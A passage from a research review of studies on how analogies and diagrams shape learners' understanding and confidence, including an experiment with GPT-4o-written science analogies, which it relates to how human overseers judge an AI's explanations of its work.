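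In the second course, about 300 students took the tutorials and answered the question the next day. The string group chose the first wrong answer more often than the sound group did, and the sound group chose the second wrong answer more often (both p < .01). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they were right. In the first course, 249 students answered five weeks after the tutorial, and only 20% were right. The string group again chose the first wrong answer more often, but the sound group did not choose the second more often.

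The second course gives stronger evidence than the circuit experiments that the analogy's source affects which mistakes people make, because the researchers chose the source and the groups were much larger. Counting only right answers would have shown no effect. The p-values are somewhat too low, because they were calculated as if the students were independent, although whole classes took the same tutorial together.

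In a later course, Podolefsky and Finkelstein combined the two sources in one tutorial. It used the string to teach that waves travel and sound to teach that they fill space, and 72 students took it. Another 74 took a tutorial without analogies. Both groups answered a similar antenna question shortly before and after:

| Share who answered correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| String and sound | 22% | 43% |
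| No analogy | 31% | 38% |

The groups ended only 5 points apart. Podolefsky stresses the gains, which were 21 points with the analogies and 7 without, but much of that difference comes from the analogy group's lower start. More convincingly, among students who at first knew that the wave fills space but not that it travels, those in the analogy group moved on to the right answer four times as often as the others. The analogy group also drew at least one correct candidate inference. Their tutorial taught that sound fills space but never stated that electromagnetic waves do, yet they learned this about as well as the students who had read it directly.

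The pictures that accompanied the analogies had a larger effect. Podolefsky and Finkelstein gave 151 students the same two analogies in nearly the same words but with different pictures. One group saw only wavy lines, another saw more realistic pictures, such as air particles bunching together and spreading apart, and a third saw both kinds side by side. Before and after the tutorial, the students compared the field at four points in a vertical row, where it is equal. Fewer than 10% were right before the tutorial. Afterwards, about a quarter of the wavy-line group were right, compared with more than half of those who saw realistic pictures and over 70% of those who saw both.

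Many of the students who answered incorrectly thought the wavy line was an object in space. One wrote, "The closer you are to the wave the stronger the E will be", where E is the electric field. In every group, fewer than 18% of students correctly answered a harder question that also required them to remember that the wave travels. Two weeks later, after lectures and homework on the subject, the wavy-line group still did worse than the other two.

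The picture can even influence which analogy a person prefers. In a quiz on sound waves with 353 other students, those who saw only a wavy line were more likely to compare sound to a string or a crowd. About half of the students in that group who made one of these comparisons then said that the motion in a sound wave is up and down, when it is actually back and forth. AI explanations often come with diagrams, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the words of an analogy may still get a mistaken idea from the diagram.

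### Heart failure as an overstretched muscle

The physics students were beginners, and the researchers tested them within days or weeks. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) focused on learners who were past the beginner stage but not yet experts. They asked medical students open-ended questions about the heart and muscles, and found that many had reduced a complicated subject to a simple analogy.

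Their main example starts from two graphs with similar shapes. When a single muscle fibre is longer, it pulls harder, up to a limit; past that limit, its pull weakens. When more blood fills the heart before a beat, the heart pumps more out, again up to a limit. In a living body, however, the second graph never turns down. Medical students commonly assume that it does, and so do some physicians and textbooks. This gives them an account of heart failure:

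1. The heart overfills, and its fibres stretch too far.
2. The overstretched fibres pull weakly, so the heart pumps less blood.
3. The blood left behind stretches the fibres further, and the heart grows weaker still.

The students' account is wrong, although each step follows from the one before. The fibres of a living heart can't stretch that far. The heart weakens because the processes that activate its muscle break down. It grows larger because it is failing, but the students took the enlargement to be the cause.

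Spiro and colleagues argue that students hold on to the error because so many things seem to support it. A muscle fiber's length resembles the heart's volume, and the fiber's pull resembles the heart's output. The graphs look alike, and it seems natural that a whole heart should behave like its parts. Failing hearts are also enlarged, as the mistaken account predicts. Students assume, too, that heart muscle works like arm or leg muscle, which Spiro and colleagues say always contracts at full activation, so they never consider activation as a cause. Spiro and colleagues summarize the students' reasoning as "If so many things point to it, it must be right." People's preference for connected inferences would also strengthen their belief in the error.

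Teachers did not supply this analogy. Students mostly arrived at it on their own, which makes it a poor model of an AI that gives an overseer a bad analogy. Other errors did come from analogies that teachers use, such as household plumbing for blood vessels. Spiro and colleagues sort the errors into eight types:

| How the analogy misleads | Source or wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A known difference has consequences that students overlook | Rigid household pipes, for blood vessels | Students treat everything that opposes blood flow as resistance |
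| The source lacks something important | Plumbing with steady pressure, for the circulation | Students ignore the push that each heartbeat gives the blood |
| Students add a feature that the target lacks | A single muscle fibre, for the whole heart | They think that an overfilled heart pumps less |
| Students give a shared feature the wrong value | Arm and leg muscle, for heart muscle | They assume that activation never varies |
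| The analogy describes without explaining | A sagging balloon, for a failing heart | Students suppose that stretching caused the failure |
| The analogy has the wrong level of detail | Connected soap bubbles, for air sacs in the lungs | Students miss the reason that small sacs don't empty into large ones, which lies inside the bubble's wall |
| A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance", for the stretchiness of vessels | Students picture vessels surrendering to the blood or obeying the nerves |
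| Loose wording suggests a false picture | "Drainage", for blood flow between heartbeats | Students think of arteries as passive, although they recoil and push the blood along |

The first type is the hardest to detect. Medical students know that blood vessels are flexible. But resistance is almost the only thing that opposes flow in a rigid pipe, so students who reason from the pipe analogy treat other influences on flow as kinds of resistance. They think, for example, that stretchiness matters only because it changes a vessel's width. Asking them whether blood vessels are rigid would not reveal this mistake, just as asking the clinic's manager whether a list of appointments can smell would not reveal a misunderstanding of the AI's explanation.

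### Correcting one analogy with another

The simplest remedy is to say where an analogy stops working. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss the comparison of a cell to a restaurant kitchen. The analogy has gaps, since kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two and nothing in them matches the processes that control which genes are active. They argue that it can still be valuable if the instructor recognises its shortcomings, because it emphasises the most important relations and leaves out distracting detail.

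Spiro and colleagues are much less optimistic about warnings. They report that misconceptions occurred even when teachers and textbooks stressed that an analogy was inadequate, and that over time students tended to remember the analogy and forget the qualifications. The two views are compatible if an analogy is useful in a first lesson and harmful later, but an overseer often decides right after the first lesson. Gray and Holyoak's condition also requires an instructor who knows the analogy's shortcomings, and an overseer can't assume that the AI whose work needs checking knows them.

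The remedy that Spiro and colleagues propose is to correct an analogy with another analogy. They use muscle fibres as their example. Teachers often compare the parts of a fibre that produce force to a rowing crew, because small oar-like elements do the pulling. The comparison wrongly suggests that the elements pull in time with each other, and that they can get tangled like oars. It also leaves out the fact that a fibre gets narrower as it gets longer. A teacher who follows the remedy would:

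1. keep the rowing crew for what it explains well;
2. list what it leaves out, what it gets wrong and what it puts in the wrong focus;
3. find another familiar thing that is right where the crew is wrong, such as something that thins as it stretches;
4. combine the sources into one composite picture, and teach students which part of it to use for which question.

The evidence for this remedy is weak. Spiro and colleagues argue for it and work through the muscle example, but they don't compare students who learned from one analogy with students who learned from several. The evidence for the problem has gaps too. They collected their examples from studies with other aims, and they leave the methods and specific results to other papers. A match between a student's error and an analogy doesn't prove that the analogy caused the error, because some students may have made the error first and then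 found an analogy that fitted.

Podolefsky and Finkelstein's tutorial with both string and sound analogies is close to what Spiro and colleagues recommend, since each analogy supplied a fact that the other obscured. But its comparison group had no analogy, so the result can't show that two analogies are better than one. The experiments with the tumour puzzle suggest that two analogies help if people have to compare them, and an overseer who reads one after the other may not compare them.

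A second analogy can also make things worse. The medical students already compared the failing heart to a single fibre, the muscle of an arm or leg, and a sagging balloon. All of these analogies suggested overstretching, so each made the others more convincing. A second analogy helps only if it conflicts with the first where the first is wrong, and whoever chooses it has to know where that is. An AI that has misunderstood its own change to the clinic's website could produce five analogies for it, all with the same mistake. The manager would probably do better to ask for an analogy in which the change goes wrong.

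### Readers who already know the subject

Many overseers are specialists, but most of the physics evidence comes from beginners. Spiro and colleagues believe this difference matters a great deal, because a method that helps beginners can harm more advanced learners, and the reverse can also happen. A beginner gains something from a rough idea of the heart, but a medical student who keeps that idea may have trouble with the complications that come next.

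A software engineer who reviews an AI's code is often in the medical student's position. She may not know the particular database, but she knows enough about programming to find a simple account plausible and fit it into what she already believes. Physicians and textbook authors sometimes make the students' error about heart failure too, which suggests that expertise doesn't always protect people. But Spiro and colleagues give no error rates for beginners and experts, so their examples don't show how much it helps.

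Experts may be better at using analogies they make themselves. Podolefsky reports that when Clement gave the problem of the two springs to ten professors and advanced graduate students in technical fields, seven of them came up with useful analogies, 31 in all. They produced 18 of these by altering the original problem and only 8 by recalling something similar. An altered problem is mostly the same as the original, so an expert can see exactly what has changed and ask whether it matters. For a specialist, an AI might do better to offer a simpler version of the same software than to compare, say, a database to milk in a fridge, since the two differ in almost every respect.

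Podolefsky also compared stronger and weaker students in the experiment with three sets of pictures. Earlier work by Goldstone and Sakamoto found that the realism of a picture affected how much weaker students learned but made little difference to stronger ones. When Podolefsky divided the class by course grade, the two halves did not differ significantly in their results after the tutorial (p = .19), and even typically strong students seemed to learn less from wavy lines alone. But course grades are a rough guide to what someone knows about waves, and every student in the class was still new to electromagnetic waves.

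A proper test would give the same explanations to people who know a subject and people who don't, and ask more than one kind of question. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, by Donnelly and McDaniel, provides a suitable design. People learned scientific concepts either in literal wording or through an analogy, then answered multiple-choice questions on basic details and on what those details imply. Keeping the two scores separate is especially important with experts. An engineer who already understands why stored copies save time doesn't need an analogy to milk in a fridge, but she does need to know how often this copy refreshes, and she could miss that detail if the explanation gives its space to the analogy.

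## Science texts with analogies and readers' confidence

Most of the experiments on physics teaching measured what students learned from analogies, but few measured how well the students thought they had learned it. Psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago have measured both for more than a decade in studies of science texts. By comparing the two, they can test whether readers know which topics they have misunderstood, and whether analogies make this harder to recognize.

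The first of these studies was Jaeger and Wiley's *Reading an analogy can cause the illusion of comprehension* (2015). Despite its title, it found no general rise in readers' confidence, according to Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley's *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (2025). Where analogies did make readers more overconfident, it was mainly because they had understood less.

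### Confidence in the wrong topics

Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018), in *When Analogies Harm*, studied relative accuracy, which is how well a reader's confidence in each topic matches their score on it. In their first experiment, 83 students read five texts of about 550 words on atoms, vision, blood circulation, weather and lightning. About half read longer versions, with roughly 190 extra words that explained an analogy in detail. For example, the longer text on vision described how a camera captures an image, and the one on weather described air rushing out of a balloon.

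After each text, the students predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly. They then took the tests, which asked mainly about causes and connections, and finally wrote down what they had based their predictions on. The analogies did not raise the predictions or the scores.

For the second experiment, with 98 students, Wiley and colleagues changed the materials so that students would learn from the analogies. They dropped the text on atoms, because its solar-system analogy was the only one that seemed not to have helped, and added texts on hormones and global warming. They also spread each analogy through its text instead of presenting it in one block, and gave everyone a practice test. This time the analogies improved scores. Students who read them averaged about 2.6 correct answers out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the others, but their predictions were again no higher.

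Wiley and colleagues then sorted the students by what they wrote about their predictions. Some had asked themselves whether they could explain or connect the main ideas. The rest, 113 of the 181 students in the two experiments, had based their predictions on how easy or interesting the text was, or how much of it they expected to remember. The table gives the average relative accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that confidence is unrelated to scores.

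| What readers judged by | First experiment, no analogies | First experiment, analogies | Second experiment, no analogies | Second experiment, analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease, interest or memory | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Ability to explain or connect ideas | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Without analogies, readers' relative accuracy did not depend on how they judged their understanding. Both kinds of reader were a little below the average of about 0.27 that Wiley and colleagues report for studies of this type. With analogies, readers who judged by ease, interest or memory had negative relative accuracy. This happened even in the second experiment, where the analogies had helped them learn more, so researchers who measured only learning would have considered the analogies a success.

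Wiley and colleagues conclude that these readers did worst on the topics they thought they had understood best. The averages are rather small for so strong a conclusion. Neither average differs reliably from zero by itself, and even a true value of −0.12 would mean that confidence was nearly useless for predicting performance, not that higher confidence reliably went with worse performance. The drop from the analogy-free texts was statistically significant only in the second experiment (p = .03). The apparent gain among readers who judged by their ability to explain was not significant in either experiment.

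Wiley and colleagues suggest that the effect of analogies on confidence differs by reader and topic, which could explain how analogies disturb the ranking of topics without raising average confidence. Someone who has handled many balloons but never looked inside a camera may feel surer about weather and less sure about vision. Their average confidence stays the same, but they have a worse idea of which topic to reread. A reviewer with time to examine only a few of an AI's changes would have the same difficulty choosing which ones to examine.

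The students were mostly in their first year and came from an introductory psychology course. Wiley and colleagues chose them because they were unlikely to know the science already. Many were also not strong readers. In each experiment, between a third and a half of those who reported their scores on a standard reading test were at or below the college benchmark. Professional overseers will usually read better than these students, and many will know more about the subject, but some, like the clinic's manager, will know no more than the students did.

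### Judging by whether one could explain it

The students in the first two experiments chose how to judge their understanding, and those who tried to explain the ideas may have been more careful readers in other ways. In a third experiment, Wiley and colleagues therefore assigned the way of judging at random. All 100 students read texts with analogies. The researchers asked half of them to consider whether they could answer questions about how and why a process happens, and whether they could explain it to a friend. They asked the other half to consider how easy, interesting and familiar the text seemed, and how much of it they would remember.

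Relative accuracy, measured by Pearson correlation, averaged 0.34 among students who thought about explaining and 0.06 among the others (p = .0001). The difference was not significant with gamma (0.18 and 0.07) or with a third measure. Pearson correlations depend on how far apart a student's predictions are, while gamma depends only on whether predictions and scores put each pair of topics in the same order. Wiley and colleagues prefer Pearson because predictions and scores both ran from 0 to 5, and on such scales gamma ignores the size of the differences, so many students end up with the same few values. In the first experiment, 51 of the 83 students had a gamma of exactly −1, 0 or 1.

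Another possible problem is that the comparison group received bad advice on how to judge their understanding, so the gap might show only that bad advice does harm. The second experiment makes this less likely. Its readers of analogies received no such advice, and their relative accuracy, averaged over both kinds of reader, was also about 0.06. The good advice therefore seems to have improved students' judgement, while the bad advice made little difference.

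The third experiment had no group that read texts without analogies, so it can't show whether thinking about an explanation offsets harm from analogies or helps all readers. In work on the illusion of explanatory depth, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, psychologists at Binghamton University, also found that people estimated their understanding more accurately when they considered how an item physically works instead of what it can be used for. This suggests that the advice is useful beyond texts with analogies.

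This advice is easy for an overseer to follow. The clinic's manager could ask herself whether she can explain to a receptionist how the website determines when to replace its stored copy. The comparison with milk doesn't explain that, and she would probably notice. She could then ask the AI a specific question instead of relying on a vague feeling that she had understood.

### Single sentences from geology textbooks

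The analogies in the 2018 experiments came with a detailed mapping, but most textbook analogies don't. Griffin and colleagues cite a survey of seven widely used textbooks and online resources for introductory geoscience, which found 874 analogies. For 81% of them, the text gave no mapping between source and target, and usually just stated that a geological process is like some everyday thing. *Getting the Most out of Analogies in the Geoscience Classroom* (LaDue and Rhoades, 2026) presents a newer count of 550 analogies from the same group of researchers. Analogies with two or more stated correspondences were more common in laboratory manuals than in textbooks.

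In *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) tested how brief analogies affect readers' confidence, using 28 analogies from geology textbooks. They first asked 76 students how familiar they were with the everyday thing each analogy drew on, such as blankets or a sponge soaking up water. The students then read 28 sentences about geology, with or without the analogies. For each sentence, they rated how familiar the geological concept was and how much of a short text about it they would understand.

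In 2025, Griffin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 61 students and 37 statements of one or two sentences. One statement explained that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock, and the version with an analogy added that oil rises above vinegar in the same way. All ratings in both studies were on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
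| Familiarity of the concept (2024) | 2.03 | 2.90 |
| Expected understanding (2024) | 2.62 | 3.24 |
| Expected understanding (2025) | 2.96 | 3.45 |

In the 2025 experiment, none of the 37 concepts had a lower average rating with its analogy than without it. The analogies also made the statements more complicated and about nine words longer. Within each group, students gave lower ratings to harder statements, so these changes should have lowered the ratings.

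Neither experiment tested what the students understood, so it is less certain whether the extra confidence was an illusion. The students were also predicting how well they would understand a text they hadn't seen. A student who reads a sentence with a helpful comparison might reasonably expect the rest of the text to have more such comparisons.

### The same sentences in longer texts

In their second experiment in 2025, Griffin and colleagues put the same 37 statements back into textbook passages of 900 to 1,100 words on six topics, including glaciers, earthquakes and groundwater. Each passage had about six analogies, including one at the start and one at the end. Fifty-four students read the passages with either all the analogies or none. They then predicted their scores on five questions per topic before taking the tests.

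The analogies had no detectable effect on readers' confidence (p = .96). The experiment was small, but the two groups' predictions were so close that an effect as large as the one for single sentences (about 0.7 standard deviations) is unlikely. An effect half that size is still possible.

The analogies did not improve scores either. Over all six topics, students who read them did not score significantly differently from those who didn't (p = .20). On two topics, weathering and the uplift of the Earth's crust, they scored lower (p = .05 and .06). One such result among six topics could easily be chance, though two in the same direction are harder to dismiss. On weathering, the students who read analogies overestimated their scores by 1.07 questions out of 5, compared with 0.23 for the others, mostly because they had understood less.

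Students may have done poorly on uplift because they didn't know the things the crust was compared to. Geologists often compare the slow rise and fall of the crust to a ship that rises as cargo comes off and sinks lower as cargo goes on. In the 2024 study, most students rated their familiarity with both loading and unloading a ship below the middle of the scale. An object that is familiar to a textbook writer may be as unfamiliar to a student as the geology. Reservoirs were similarly unfamiliar to Gentner and Gentner's students.

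A test of five multiple-choice questions may also be too coarse to detect what an analogy teaches. In *Evaluating the effects of analogy enriched text on the learning of science*, Vosniadou and Skopeliti argue that researchers disagree about texts with analogies partly because they measure learning differently and study readers with different prior knowledge. They built a measure that counts small improvements on what each reader believed beforehand. A reader who replaces a wrong idea with a less wrong one would score higher on that measure but might not answer any more multiple-choice questions correctly.

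The students were overconfident whether or not they read analogies. They expected to answer 1.19 more of the 5 questions correctly than they did, an overestimate of 24 percentage points. Griffin and colleagues use this to question part of Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth. In that work, people's ratings of their own understanding dropped when they tried to explain a device, then rose after they read an expert's explanation, sometimes above the starting level. Rozenblit and Keil took the rise as a sign that people had read and understood the expert's explanation. Griffin and colleagues suspect that reading it brought the illusion back.

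If they are right, an overseer who tries to explain a change, gets stuck and then asks the AI for help may regain confidence without good reason. After reading the AI's answer, the manager who couldn't tell the receptionist how the copy gets replaced would need to try explaining it again without looking at the answer.

### Familiarity mistaken for understanding

Griffin and colleagues propose that familiarity transfers from an analogy's source to its target. When something readers know well, such as a blanket or salad dressing, appears beside an unfamiliar geological term, they mistake their familiarity with it for an understanding of the geology. If they don't also apply what they know about causes in the familiar case, they become more confident without understanding the geology any better.

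The best direct evidence comes from the 2024 study. Among students who read sentences with the analogies, those more familiar with the sources expected to understand more of the geology (r = .53, p < .001). Among students who read them without the analogies, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = .25, p = .13). The researchers treat this as a difference between the groups, but each group had fewer than 40 students, and a standard comparison of the two correlations is not significant (p ≈ .16). The results are consistent with the transfer of familiarity but don't establish it.

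Familiarity may not explain the effect either, because the sources were also more concrete and easier to picture than the geological concepts. A boat settling lower as workers load it is easier to imagine in motion than a continent sinking over thousands of years. Rozenblit and Keil found that people were more overconfident about devices whose parts they could see. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need sources that are familiar but hard to picture.

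The longer texts are a bigger problem for the idea that familiarity simply transfers, because confidence should then have risen in these texts too, and it didn't in 2015, 2018 or 2025. The first of two reasons Griffin and colleagues offer is that analogies lengthen a text, and readers are less confident about longer texts. This is not very convincing, because the analogies added only about 64 words to each passage of roughly 1,000, whereas they lengthened the single statements by a much larger proportion and still raised confidence.

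Their other reason is more plausible. The statements with analogies made up only about a quarter of the sentences in each passage. By the end, a reader has met many other ideas and has followed or lost the argument in places, so the feeling that came from the salad dressing analogy is only a small part of what the reader has to judge by.

Wiley and colleagues' account still doesn't fit the 2018 results neatly. It requires analogies to raise readers' confidence on some topics and lower it by about as much on others, but in the single-sentence experiments, analogies raised average confidence on nearly everything. Both could be true if readers of a long text compare its analogy with those in other texts and feel less confident when it seems odd or dull. No experiment has yet measured how familiar each reader finds each analogy's source and checked whether confidence in the longer texts varies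 with it.

Wiley and colleagues considered another possibility, that readers judge how well they understand the analogy itself. Someone who reads about a parked car heating up in the sun may correctly feel that they understand the car, then use that feeling to judge how well they understand global warming. In their third experiment, the researchers added an analogy to the practice text but not to the practice questions, so that students would know they wouldn't be tested on it.

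A general belief that analogies help people learn would not explain the results, because it would have raised average confidence in the long texts too. Readers do seem to have such a belief about pictures. Wiley and colleagues describe an experiment by Serra and Dunlosky (2010) in which students predicted higher scores on a text about lightning when it came with photographs of lightning strikes, although the photographs did not help them learn.

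### Results from 2026

The geology experiments are part of a continuing project. According to ECR Hub's summary, *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, the researchers also plan to measure whether students go back to the topics they most need to study, a decision similar to an overseer's choice of what to check. Some experiments will test a short tutorial on how to map an analogy's familiar source onto the new topic, and a warning that a familiar source can inflate confidence.

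A conference abstract from April 2026, *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, reports worse effects from analogies than the 2025 experiments found. Students in an introductory geoscience laboratory course read textbook passages with or without simple analogies. The analogies harmed both their understanding and how accurately they judged it. Because these students were enrolled in a geoscience course, the harm is not limited to psychology students who read about the subject for course credit. The abstract gives no sample size or effect size.

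It also complicates the advice to judge one's understanding by one's ability to explain. Students who judged by their own grasp of the material were more accurate than those who used rules of thumb such as how easy the text felt, especially when the texts had no analogies. In the 2018 experiments, the difference appeared only when the texts had analogies. One possible reason is that the 2018 analogies came with a full mapping, which careful readers could use to test their understanding. A bare comparison gives them much less to test against. If so, the advice may protect overseers least from bare comparisons, which are also the quickest analogies to write.

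In a 2026 poster, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues report that simple analogies inflated readers' confidence without improving their understanding, this time in excerpts of about 1,000 words. The 2025 experiment, by contrast, found no rise in confidence at this length. The new experiment added a group who saw analogies on only some topics. This may be a fairer test, because an AI system is likely to use analogies for some changes and not others.

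Results were better when the analogy included an explanation. A textbook compares a spreading glacier to honey on a plate. The researchers' longer version adds that honey is too weak to pile up in a column where it lands, so it flows outward into a wide, thin layer. Readers can then apply the same cause to ice. According to the poster, combining such explanations with images improved both readers' understanding and their judgement of it. LaDue and Rhoades, who work on the same project, also report that richer analogies improve understanding, but that adding images doesn't help. Until the researchers publish the experiments in full, the evidence is stronger for the explanations than for the images.

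LaDue and Rhoades also state that simple analogies inflate novices' confidence even when the analogies make no sense, but they cite the 2025 paper by Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, whose experiments used only ordinary textbook analogies. Evidence that nonsensical analogies have this effect would strongly support the transfer of familiarity, because such analogies can't improve anyone's understanding.

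Nearly all of these readers were novices, and analogies may affect other people differently. Jaeger, Taylor and Wiley (2016) found that an analogy spread through a text on the El Niño weather pattern helped students with weak spatial skills, while students with strong spatial skills understood more without one. Wiley and colleagues also cite Donnelly and McDaniel's (2000) suggestion that an analogy can restrict or oversimplify a knowledgeable reader's thinking, and they call the effect of analogies on such a reader's confidence "an open question".

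### Whether an AI answer is more like a sentence or a chapter

Analogies reliably raised readers' confidence when the text was a single sentence, but mostly failed to when it was a 1,000-word passage. A typical AI answer falls between these lengths. If it had one analogy in 150 or 200 words, it would use analogies about as often as Griffin and colleagues' long passages did. But it would have far less surrounding explanation, so readers would have fewer chances to notice that they hadn't understood.

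How people read matters as much as length. Griffin and colleagues point out that students often skim a textbook for its key sentences, so their reading is more like the first 2025 experiment than the second. They worry that an analogy in a key sentence could keep students from noticing that a concept is unfamiliar and needs closer study. Overseers have even more reason to skim. The experts in Faas and colleagues' study had about 15 seconds for each answer, enough to read a sentence or two of explanation but not a page.

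A short AI answer read by an overseer in a hurry is probably closer to the single sentence, so an analogy in it is likely to add some confidence. An engineer who works through a full technical report is closer to the students who read the long passages. Analogies might not raise the engineer's overall confidence, but they could still mislead the engineer about which parts to recheck. Both comparisons are indirect because the students read textbook material and never had to decide whether a claim was true.

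The order of an answer may also determine which case applies. If the AI's message to the clinic's manager opens with the analogy of milk in a fridge, she may feel she understands enough and approve the change without reading further. Then neither a later sentence about how often the copy refreshes nor the lack of one can lower her confidence.

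## GPT-4o's analogies in a high school

In a classroom test in China, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, gave students analogies written by GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Some students started with the analogy and skipped the fuller explanation if the analogy seemed to answer the question, as the clinic's manager might. The test is closer to an overseer's situation than the geology experiments were, because an AI wrote the analogies, nobody corrected them, and one of the four was wrong.

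### How the analogies went wrong

Shao and colleagues chose ten concepts from Chinese high-school textbooks, five in physics and five in biology, and had GPT-4o write three analogies for each. The prompt contained the textbook passage and three rules: the objects compared should have little in common, the relations among them should be very similar, and the source should be familiar from everyday life. The first two rules are essentially structure-mapping theory written as instructions.

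Three of the researchers then checked the 30 analogies and found 16 correct. They sorted the errors in the others into four types, added a rule against each type to the prompt, and had GPT-4o write 30 more. Of these, 16 were also correct. Some analogies contained more than one error. Finally, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the best of the three candidates for each concept.

| | First prompt (30 analogies) | Prompt with rules against errors (30) | GPT-4o's own choices (10) |
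|---|---|---|---|
| The source breaks physical laws or common sense | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| The analogy misrepresents the concept | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Objects have inconsistent roles | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The text contradicts itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct analogies | 16 | 16 | 6 |

GPT-4o was not much use at checking its own analogies either. Six of the analogies it chose were correct, and picking one candidate per concept at random would have given five or six on average.

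GPT-4o's analogy for nuclear fission contains three of the four types of error. In fission, a neutron splits a large atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. GPT-4o compared this to cutting a watermelon in half. The knife stands for the neutrons and the splashing juice for the energy, but the seeds then stand for neutrons too. The chain reaction depends on the seeds flying out, hitting other watermelons and causing those to be cut, which seeds can't do.

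A reader doesn't need to know physics to see that a seed can't cut a watermelon. Likewise, if the clinic's manager read carefully, she could notice when an analogy describes something impossible, contradicts itself or changes an object's role, but not when it makes sense and misrepresents the database.

GPT-4o did much better in biology than in physics. All five analogies it chose for biology were correct. In physics, three of the five were wrong, and a fourth was an example rather than an analogy (an ambulance driving past, for the Doppler effect). The fifth was for wave-particle duality, the fact that light behaves both as a wave and as particles. It was correct but required students to imagine an object that doesn't exist, an amusement-park ride that is both a slide and a trampoline.

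### More accurate in biology, more confident in both subjects

For the test, Shao and colleagues used two of the correct biology analogies, the imaginary ride and the faulty watermelon. They randomly divided 49 students aged 15 to 17 into two groups. One group received textbook explanations of four concepts that the students had not yet studied. The other received the same explanations with GPT-4o's analogy placed before each. The students had 25 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions, five per concept, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Five students left too many questions blank, so the analysis covered 44 papers, 22 from each group. Shao and colleagues report these averages:

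| | Textbook only | Textbook and analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions answered correctly | 40.0% | 47.7% |
| Physics questions answered correctly | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| Confidence in biology answers | 2.41 | 2.98 |
| Confidence in physics answers | 3.02 | 3.45 |

The gain in biology was statistically significant (p = .042), but the gain in physics was not. Confidence rose significantly in both subjects. Shao and colleagues conclude that analogies help more in biology than in physics and often make students overconfident.

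The conclusion about subjects is doubtful, because the biology analogies were both good and the physics analogies were not. The results for the separate questions allow a comparison by concept:

| Concept | Quality of the analogy | Change in share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Immune response | Correct | +8 points |
| Blood sugar regulation | Correct | +7 points |
| Wave-particle duality | Correct, but with an imaginary object | +8 points |
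| Nuclear fission and fusion | Wrong | −2 points |

Students gained about as much from the correct physics analogy as from the biology ones. The only concept without a gain was fission, which had a faulty analogy, so the quality of the analogies could explain the whole difference between the subjects. But fission was also the easiest topic. Every student in both groups answered two of its five questions correctly, which left little room for any analogy to change the scores.

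All of these numbers are uncertain. The biology gain is less than one question in ten, among 44 students at one school. Shao and colleagues compared accuracy and confidence for the whole test, each subject, each concept and each question, making about 50 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if analogies had no effect, two or three comparisons would probably fall below p = .05. A standard correction for only the six comparisons of overall and subject averages would require p < .0083, and the smallest p-value among them was .014. The rise in confidence is more believable because it appeared in both subjects and resembles what Griffin and colleagues found with single sentences about geology. But the analogy group also had more to read, and no group received an equally long explanation without an analogy, so any extra explanation might have had the same effect.

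Confidence was rated from 1 to 5 and accuracy was a percentage of correct answers, so overconfidence can't be measured by subtracting one from the other. Shao and colleagues instead infer it from cases where confidence rose significantly but accuracy did not. Their clearest example is wave-particle duality, where the confidence gain had a p-value of .025. But accuracy on that concept rose by about 8 points, as much as in biology. With 22 students per group, the study was too small to distinguish such a gain from chance, so some of the extra confidence may have been deserved.

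Students' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. For each concept, within each group, the correlation between the two was between −0.2 and 0.2 (by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1). This was also true of students who saw no analogies, so analogies can't be the reason. The analogies made students more confident without making confidence a better sign of who was right. A manager deciding which of an overseer's approvals to trust would learn little from asking how confident the overseer had felt.

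### A correct analogy with a gap

GPT-4o compared the immune system to a city's police and security services, and the researchers found no errors in the comparison. The comparison included the fact that plasma cells release antibodies to eliminate antigens, the foreign substances that provoke an immune response, but left out that other cells, such as B cells, recognise antigens. The textbook explanation on the same handout covered both facts.

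On one question about immune response, six fewer students answered correctly with the analogy than without it, a difference of 27 percentage points. Judging by the wrong answers, some students seem to have believed that plasma cells recognise antigens. The police in the analogy may have given them this idea, since officers who arrest a suspect usually have to recognise him too. With so few students, the drop could be chance (p = .116). On two other questions about immune response, seven more students answered correctly with the analogy, which could also be chance (p = .067 for each).

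Interviews after the test suggest how students could miss a fact printed in the handout. Two of the four students interviewed from the analogy group described reading the analogy first, answering, and "not revisiting the textbook if the answers seemed clear from the analogy". Another valued analogies as a quick overview of the long biology explanations. This approach saves time and works when the analogy contains the answer.

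Some students also recognised that the fission analogy was wrong. They had a correct explanation beside it, and the watermelon was odd enough to raise suspicion, whereas the police analogy seemed ordinary. An overseer's equivalent of the textbook is the code or data itself, which takes far longer to read than a page of biology, so an overseer is more tempted to stop at the analogy.

### Teachers as editors

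After the test, Shao and colleagues asked what would happen if teachers corrected the analogies first. They interviewed a physics teacher and a biology teacher. The physics teacher blamed the faults in the watermelon analogy on trying to match every feature of fission to something familiar. A chain reaction is like falling dominoes, but the conversion of mass into energy has no everyday counterpart, and forcing one produces errors. Both teachers preferred to use an analogy for a single aspect of a concept and have students learn the rest through direct explanation or memorisation.

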